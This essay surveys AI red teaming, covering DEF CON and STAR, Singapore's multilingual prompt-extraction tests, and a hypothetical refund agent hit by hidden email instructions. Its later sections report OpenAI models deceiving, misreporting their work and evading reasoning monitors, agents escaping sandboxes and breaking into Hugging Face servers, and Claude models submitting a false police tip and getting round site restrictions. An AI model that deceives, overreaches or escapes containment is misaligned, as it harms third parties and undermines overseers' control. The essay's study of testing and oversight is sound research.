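Before testers can look for harmful answers, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* that AI companies rarely explain how they make this decision or why their own staff are the right people to make it. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes from inside the industry.

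Gillespie and colleagues draw their main evidence from the history of social media. Early platforms asked their own engineers to judge which posts to remove, and the rule was roughly to remove anything that made them feel bad. The engineers were much less varied than the platforms' users and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies starting in the same way. Employees who red-team models usually know how the models work but have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. OpenAI did consult more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, though most came from cybersecurity or trust-and-safety work, which deals with abuse on online services.

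An analogy cannot show that AI red teams are making the same mistakes, and Gillespie and colleagues present their essay as a call for research. The analogy does suggest that people with different backgrounds may find or recognise different failures, which red-teaming exercises can check.

### What 2,244 people tried

The public event at DEF CON in August 2023 let almost anyone willing to queue test AI models. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial results, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 students whom one of the organisers had flown in from 18 states. They chose from 21 tasks and held 17,469 conversations with eight models. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42% (the slides list 45.39%, which does not match their totals).

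The organisers published a fuller analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. The most successful methods were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were an authority on the subject, and the model often agreed with them even when they were wrong. An honest customer who confidently misstates the bank's overdraft rules might get the same agreement, and a test that imitates only criminals could miss that risk.

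However, the large crowd did not cover the tasks evenly. Almost a quarter of the conversations went to two tasks, getting a model to reveal an invented credit card number and getting it to do a sum wrong. Only 275 conversations, fewer than 2%, were attempts to get false information about citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or files taxes. Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in other exercises, where testers with limited time kept returning to whatever produced bad answers most easily.

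### Matching testers to the people affected

Google DeepMind tried to solve the coverage problem by telling testers what to attack. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people, who produced and judged 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. For each conversation, software randomly combined instructions on which rule to get the model to break, how hostile to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic.

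Random combinations let the researchers compare groups afterwards without collecting more data. The model's failures depended on the combination of race and gender, not just on each separately. In exploratory tests, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A team that tested "women" and "Black people" as separate categories could have missed this.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who attacks the model and who judges its answers. Members of the target group made about half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders made the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly, but who judged the answers did seem to matter. The table shows how often judges decided that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

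| Rule | Judges from the target group | Other judges | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No |

Weidinger and colleagues also give overall rates, but these are unreliable. For outside judges, they report 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither figure is consistent with a rate of 41% on both rules.

Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often accepted an answer because it contained a refusal or a disclaimer. But most conversations had judges from only one of the two groups, so some of the difference may come from the conversations themselves. Judges who object more often are also not necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent measure of whether a remark is hateful. Weidinger and colleagues reply that people who live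 with a stereotype have the best claim to recognise it. That is a reasonable argument about whose judgement should count, though the experiment cannot prove it. The results suggest that an organisation with a small budget should recruit varied judges before varied attackers.

Testers may look in the wrong places even in carefully planned exercises. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three exercises (STAR, DEF CON and Anthropic's early work with crowd workers) and real conversations that users of a proprietary system had flagged as unsatisfactory, and sorted them all into 20 groups by subject. Two of the groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, held 44% of the flagged conversations but only 0.6% to 1.3% of those from each exercise. The gap shows that testers rarely tried the kinds of request that users complained about most. It doesn't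 measure missed dangers, because users often flag answers that are merely unhelpful and STAR's testers could not upload documents.

### Testing outside English

Most red teaming has used English and Western examples. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, has organised two exercises to test whether safeguards also hold in Asia.

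IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. They were told to act like well-meaning users. Beforehand, they discussed which prejudices mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste, which a widely used American bias test would miss because it isn't one of the test's nine categories.

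Trained judges accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the experts flagged. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, a model might generalise when asked which Chinese city was the richest, but avoid doing so when asked which was the poorest. About 86% of the successes took only one message, but the scoring encouraged this by giving three points for a success that took one message and one point for a success that took three.

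IMDA also found that 69% of the successes were in regional languages and 31% in English, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. However, these percentages don't measure how often attempts in each language succeeded. If the experts had made 69% of their attempts in regional languages, equally strong safeguards would have produced the same result. IMDA acknowledges that the experts' command of each language also affected the results somewhat.

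The second exercise, in January 2026, measured the share of attempts that succeeded. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text, which stood in for confidential data, from seven simulated AI applications. Each person attacked the applications in English and in a language of their own country, in either order. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types.

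| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intention in the wording | 48% | 59% |
| Asking for the text in an altered or encoded form | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that the applications were more vulnerable to most types of attack in regional languages than in English. This is true of three rows in the table, but the difference in one of them is a single point, so most of the evidence comes from the other two. Appeals to authority or custom worked better in English. Language may not explain all of the difference, because each country's regional-language applications ran on one of two models, and the models may have differed in strength.

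Judging by the testers' experience, a developer can't test one Asian language and assume that the result holds for the rest. Vietnamese testers used a method that let them finish the easy challenges within 30 minutes, but it worked much less well when they tried it on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Cambodian testers extracted a password in Khmer after a request in English had failed, although IMDA notes that the Khmer request was also more subtle.

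### When judges disagree

Testers at the first Singapore exercise flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and the judges accepted six in ten. A later online round with 308 participants had almost the same result, with 1,887 of 3,104 flagged answers accepted. Acceptance rates varied considerably between countries and languages, partly because people had different ideas of what bias is.

Some cases were hard to judge. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as too narrow, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other testers forced a model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have picked whichever group came first in the question, and nobody had reversed the order to check. Judges had to label every answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and some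 wanted a scale.

STAR did use a scale, with four points, and Weidinger and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The judges' agreement score was 0.50, on a scale where 1 means they always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce. They therefore disagreed half as much as they would have by answering at random. When two judges' ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both judges' reasons, then gave a rating and explained it. The researchers kept all three ratings.

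This procedure helps because judges disagree for different reasons. Some of STAR's judges interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story could break a rule, and clearer instructions would fix that. Others interpreted the instructions the same way but still reached different answers. A majority vote hides which kind of disagreement occurred, and it can outvote the only judge who recognises an insult. The developer still has to decide whether to change the model, but with the reasons written down, it knows why the judges disagreed.

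### What Microsoft leaves to people

In 2025 Microsoft published eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 generative AI products. The company automates much of this work with a tool called PyRIT, which can run attacks and grade the answers. But Microsoft says people remain essential for deciding which risks matter most, designing attacks on whole systems and assessing nuanced harms. Some risks call for expert knowledge, cultural understanding or emotional intelligence.

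The bank's assistant would need such judges if a customer told it that debt had made life unbearable. A nurse or a debt adviser could judge the reply, and might also think of testing how the assistant responds to such a message.

Other flaws lie outside the model. Microsoft's five case studies cover ordinary security weaknesses as well as biased output and psychological harm. One of Microsoft's lessons is that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones. For example, if the bank's assistant opened customers' documents with an outdated program, an attacker might break in through that program however well the model resisted jailbreaks. Someone who examined only the model would miss this weakness, which a conventional security tester might find quickly.

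Microsoft's lessons come from unusually wide experience, but they summarise what its staff learned, not the results of an experiment. Another company can't use them to work out how many flaws it would miss by relying on automation alone.

### The people who do the testing

In the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people online began attacking chatbots on their own initiative. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 of them, including research scientists, an artist and someone who managed stock at a cannabis farm. Most were driven by curiosity and fun, and to some extent by concern about harm. They shared what they found and built on each other's methods, and the researchers catalogued 35 of these methods. This sharing is one reason to treat red teaming as group work even when each person works alone.

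The interviewees were enthusiasts, and mostly men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The interviews took place before most companies had formal red teams, so they may not describe today's professionals. But if many testers still follow their curiosity, that may help explain why so many people at DEF CON chose the credit card puzzle over misinformation about voting.

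Professional testers can't always choose tasks they enjoy. Gillespie and colleagues describe workers who have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would ask, and read the model's responses. Doing the job well exposes them to more disturbing material. Content moderators, who review what other people post, can develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Red teamers face a further risk because they write the requests themselves, and repeatedly acting against one's own morals can cause lasting guilt. Gillespie and colleagues found little research on how often red teamers suffer these harms, so the comparison with moderators is a reason for caution but doesn't show how common the harms are.

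Employers can warn testers about the material, give them breaks and let them refuse topics. STAR included rest periods and a way to opt out, and paid testers by time so that they had no reason to rush. Counselling is useful only if people feel able to use it. Nobody visited the on-call therapists at DEF CON, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe, but participants may have needed help and not asked for it. Talking to others who do the same work seems to help moderators a good deal, but this is difficult for testers who work alone for a contractor or have signed a confidentiality agreement.

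Automation can spare people some of this exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that it will also make companies less willing to pay for the care of the remaining workers, because the work will seem not to need people.

### Is public participation for show?

A company can invite hundreds of people to test a model, announce the test, and change nothing. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. Singh and colleagues say the public usually gets to test a system only after a company has built it and made the most important choices. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking people from marginalised groups to explain their own mistreatment, often without pay, can exploit them.

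Organisers can address some of this through the design of an event. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes DEF CON's 2024 exercise as less flashy and more procedural than the one in 2023. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned cash for showing that its public documentation needed more information about the model's purpose, capabilities or dangers. A panel from the model's own safety programme ruled on each report. Participants therefore had a definite way to bring about changes, but only to the documentation, and the developer's representatives made the final decision.

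Singh and colleagues also argue that public events are educational, because people who have made a chatbot fail are better prepared to live with one. That may well be true, but it would justify holding the event even if the developer learned nothing, so it doesn't address the criticism that companies ignore the findings.

### Results without a comparison

Results from these exercises are hard to compare. At DEF CON in 2023, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection, and the data did not show which company's model gave each answer. In Singapore's first exercise, testers put different questions to each model. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with older collections of data instead of running the methods side by side, so they cannot tell how much of the difference was due to their instructions.

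One reply is that these exercises exist to discover failures, and that models should be ranked with fixed tests. IMDA plans to turn its testers' findings into such tests, and STAR's random instructions would let another team repeat the same mixture of tasks on a different model. Majumdar and colleagues also want organisations to pair red teaming with conventional testing.

If a tester extracts a password in Khmer, the application has leaked it, and no control group is needed to show that. The lack of control groups is a more serious problem for the claim that a varied team finds more than a uniform one, because that claim is a comparison. Of these exercises, only STAR deliberately compared matched and unmatched people, and it found a clear difference in judging hate speech but none in attacking the model.

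None of these studies shows that team review of an AI project improved later outcomes, because none followed both reviewed projects and similar unreviewed ones. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams find ever get fixed. If the bank pays for a review of its release plan, it will rely on evidence from other kinds of decisions.

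## When do red-team findings change what an AI company does?

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for outsiders to see part of how a red-team finding leads to a decision. In 2026 it shelved a model because of its own tests, and it twice halted training after models got out of the environments meant to contain them.

### Who can stop a release

If testers at OpenAI find that a new model conceals its mistakes from users, the finding should come up at the next safety review at the latest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's development into three stages. The company first trains and tests the model in a closed environment, then lets employees use it for their work, and finally offers it to customers. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review.

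Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on the most serious risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the advisers can't block a release themselves. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. It is also unclear when the advisers must be involved, because OpenAI wrote in November only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with them.

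Paul Christiano, who joined the board committee in September 2026, does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He also says the world should judge developers by results that outsiders can verify (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). The experiments on dissent suggest that a sincere critic is worth having, but Christiano can only act on what reaches the committee.

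OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company weighs the evidence. It starts with automated tests. Some of these can show that a model hasn't reached a dangerous level of capability, but they can't show that it has, so OpenAI also uses human red teamers, outside experts and slower tests. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, since someone else may draw out more later. The company then considers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. If that is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until further safeguards reduce it.

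When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The bank, for example, might accept the risk of wrong payments as long as someone on the night shift can suspend the chat assistant, and record that condition. A manager who later wanted to cut the night shift would have to reopen the decision.

A company may still release a model after finding that it has a dangerous capability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its policy, and released it with stronger safeguards. In tests, jailbreaks also worked better than before, so the company changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings from the model's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a release. He judges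 that the change in refusals only partly solved the problem.

OpenAI can retest such a fix with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI's governance framework also allows for lighter tests whenever the company updates a model, but it does not guarantee that the people who found a failure can attack the repaired version. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models.

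Google DeepMind's process has a similar structure. Business Standard describes automated tests alongside manual red teaming by specialist teams, with separate reports on content safety and advanced capabilities. The 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework ties release more closely to a written safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a governance body must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Both companies make the final decision internally.

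### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

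This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even when stopping it hurts the company's business. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

Much less is known about the tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them. Press accounts also give no scores or pass marks and don't explain what the advisory group recommended or who made the final decision. It is also unclear whether red teamers provoked the bad behaviour or it appeared in routine tests.

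The published framework would not have helped an outsider predict the decision. It has risk tiers for loss of control, which cover deception and unauthorised actions, but OpenAI calls most of this part "exploratory". The tiers also describe what a model can do, whereas Jain complained about how Astra tended to behave.

According to its system card, the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the shelved model. An outsider would need the results of both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or relaxed its standard.

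In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The missing details strengthen this argument, because a company that can stop a release without publishing its reasons can also approve one that way. But giving the decision to someone else would not be enough unless they could also see the tests.

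### Escapes that stopped training

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

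The company also had early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Such test results can therefore affect training as well as release.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If the responsible teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An unanswered warning therefore stops the work, whereas planners at US Central Command could leave a red team's warning out of their plans without answering it.

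These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20 a model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Either the August red teaming had missed the mistake or someone had introduced it afterwards. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

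Both halts came after something had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI responds to red-team reports. A manager may doubt a tester's account of a possible escape more easily than an actual break-in at another company.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, after an initial offer of two. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. METR published its findings in late August.

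In early October OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR investigation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

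Korbak also said he received no details and nothing in writing. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

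OpenAI's full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but does not specify it. A later Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, adds that the company suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security staff found that some of them had set messages to that person to disappear. People might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to protect their privacy.

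The public evidence can't establish whether the three people dismissed had leaked secrets or whether OpenAI punished them for raising concerns. It also doesn't show that METR's findings caused the dismissals. OpenAI continued its relationship with METR, signing a new agreement in November for narrower work than METR had proposed.

The dispute does show how much an outside evaluator depends on the company's employees. They know which records exist and what is missing from them, but the company decides which information is sensitive and can dismiss them for sharing it. Even if all three dismissals were justified, an employee who is unsure of the rules has good reason to tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

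Confidentiality also has a legitimate purpose, and the Defense Science Board listed it among its conditions for a successful red team. In October, Anthropic promised METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, but it told its own employees not to share some categories of information with them, including model architectures.

### Reviewing an argument instead of attacking a model

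On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes that standard as an aspiration, because AI models can develop new abilities unpredictably, which makes it difficult to argue for their safety as rigorously as those industries do.

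A red teamer looks for an input that makes the model fail. Someone reviewing a safety case checks whether its claims are true and together support the conclusion. The review is closer to the assumptions check that the bank's second group might do on the release plan, except that the reviewer may also need to run tests.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, agreed in November to examine four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. The first column of the table gives the claims as Thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other columns illustrate how the two kinds of work differ.

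| Claim | What an attack could show | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Very little, because the claim is about past training | Which parts of the training did the company check? |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | One success would refute the claim | Could the model tell that it was in a test? |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | That an attempt is possible, but not whether one happened | Would the company's records contain an attempt? |
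| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A case that the monitors miss | Do the monitors still work on the newest model? |

Weaknesses in different claims can combine. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a clean result is less reassuring. If it can also hide its reasoning, the monitors may not reveal the problem. A reviewer could notice this combination by comparing the evidence for two of the claims, even if every attack had failed.

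Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another review, due to start in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and will read some of its safety-case documents. Meanwhile, METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. The research company Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

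### How independent are the outsiders?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says it does not have that level of access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential material. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

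The agreement also protects the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, controls what its report says within these restrictions, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This gives the committee evidence that does not depend entirely on OpenAI's managers.

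Apollo has six people and four months for its work. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complains that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

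Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For example, Transluce might find a flaw in a deception test without learning whether a manager ignored a bad result from it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which should cover how test results influence release decisions.

### What European law requires

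OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't specify which attacks to try or what success rate would be too high, and a developer's own staff may do the testing.

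Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to set up a team to challenge the decision to release a model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, comes somewhat closer. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code also treats the freedom to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but a company could offer that freedom without appointing a red team.

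Article 55 makes the model's developer responsible for adversarial testing. If the bank builds its chat assistant on another company's model, that company must test the model, but the article does not require anyone to question the bank's plan to cut its night shift.

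## Which failures does each kind of red teaming find and miss?

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can refund up to $200 without approval. For larger refunds, it sends a request to a queue, and the shop's written policy requires a member of staff to check each request before the money goes out. Before the launch, one group of testers attacks the agent and a separate team reviews the plan.

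### Three flaws in a refund agent

The testers write 500 emails, each hiding an instruction to refund an order that doesn't qualify. The agent pays out on 12 of them, or 2.4%. The reviewers might well guess that somebody will try this, but they can't tell from the plan whether it works or which wordings succeed, because that depends on how the model responds. Finding out takes many attempts. After the developer changes the agent, the testers can resend all 500 emails the same evening and start writing new ones aimed at the change.

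The reviewers ask what happens after a wrongful refund. Customer service thinks the finance department recovers the money, and finance thinks the payment company does. The payment company will reverse a refund only if the shop asks within three days, and nobody at the shop is responsible for asking. No email to the agent could expose this gap, because the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone can get the money back. The gap would cost the shop money even without an attacker, since the agent will sometimes misread an honest complaint.

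Neither group can find the most expensive flaw alone. The testers have read the policy and assume that staff check large refunds, so when a hidden instruction makes the agent request $900, they record a failed attack. This happens with 60 of the 500 emails. The reviewers talk to the clerk who runs the queue, which receives 1,200 requests a day. A seven-hour day leaves 21 seconds for each, so the clerk approves them in batches without opening the emails. The reviewers therefore know that the check doesn't work, but not that anyone can get a fraudulent request as far as the queue. When the two groups share their findings, they reclassify the 60 failed attacks as successes, which raises the attack success rate from 2.4% to 14.4%.

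A broader attack could have found this flaw without reviewers. A security red team might send its emails to the live system without warning the staff, then see whether the money arrives. The testers missed the flaw because their test stopped at the queue. Many tests of AI agents stop at a similar point because they use simulated tasks with no real staff.

### The two practices side by side

The table compares the two practices in their usual forms.

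| | Technical adversarial testing | Team-based red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular version of a model or AI product | A plan, an assumption or a decision, with the people and procedures it depends on |
| Question | Can someone make this fail, and how often? | What has to be true for this to work, and what happens if it isn't? |
| People | Security specialists, subject experts, crowds or automated attackers | A small group that mixes subject experts with good analysts from outside the project |
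| Finding | An input that causes a failure | A reasoned criticism, such as an unsupported assumption or a job that nobody has |
| Measure of success | Attack success rate, or the cost of a successful attack | Usually whether the plan changed, rarely whether the change was right |
| Cost of repetition | Low for a program that already exists, higher for people and for attacks adapted to a new defence | High, because it takes days or weeks of staff time and the same people can't see the plan afresh |
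| Typical blind spot | Whatever lies outside the threat model or the test environment | Faults that appear only when someone runs the system, especially rare ones |

A manager can also dismiss the reviewers' findings more easily than the testers'. The shop's testers can resend one of their 12 emails while the manager watches the money go out. The reviewers can only report that nobody reverses refunds, and the manager can reply that finance will surely deal with it. A shop that fixes whatever is easiest to demonstrate may therefore fix the weakness the emails exploit and leave the larger problem.

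Both groups can miss failures introduced by later changes to the system. If the shop connects the agent to its gift-card system six months after launch, the earlier tests and review will have examined the system without that connection. Majumdar and colleagues, who want red teams to review whole systems, accept that work before launch can't anticipate every problem and call for continued monitoring afterwards.

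### Claude on live websites

A real case is a harder test of the comparison. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites without anyone intending them. The models had submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in the summer. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, quotes the company's explanation that most of the cases were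 a form of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Many of these actions took place during evaluations, so the test set-up was part of what went wrong. A review team could have treated the set-up as a plan and questioned its assumptions. The analysis below is made in hindsight, which makes the right questions look obvious, and Anthropic may have asked some of them at the time.

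In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder, and Claude submitted a false tip through its form. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic acknowledges this in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A reviewer could have asked whether the list covered every way a visitor can affect the people who run a website.

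Another assumption was that somebody would notice a mistake quickly. Claude sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm, but the evaluation's design played no part in that.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two more failures with forms. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In a different evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The first test depended on the practice copy loading and staying open, and the second depended on the model recognising the last step. A team that began a premortem with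 "our test has sent a false form to a government agency" might have found both weaknesses within an hour.

The most basic question was whether the evaluations needed live websites at all. Afterwards, Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations, moved others offline and rebuilt others so their tasks no longer reach live sites, according to the passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Live testing can be useful because an agent that behaves well on a copy of a website may behave differently on the real one. A review might not have ended live testing, but it could have made someone responsible for deciding whether the realism was worth the risk.

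### What the summer's incidents add

The more serious break-ins came from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As with the refunds that nobody reverses, a reviewer could have asked which company had to confirm before each run that the environment was offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its monitoring work had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

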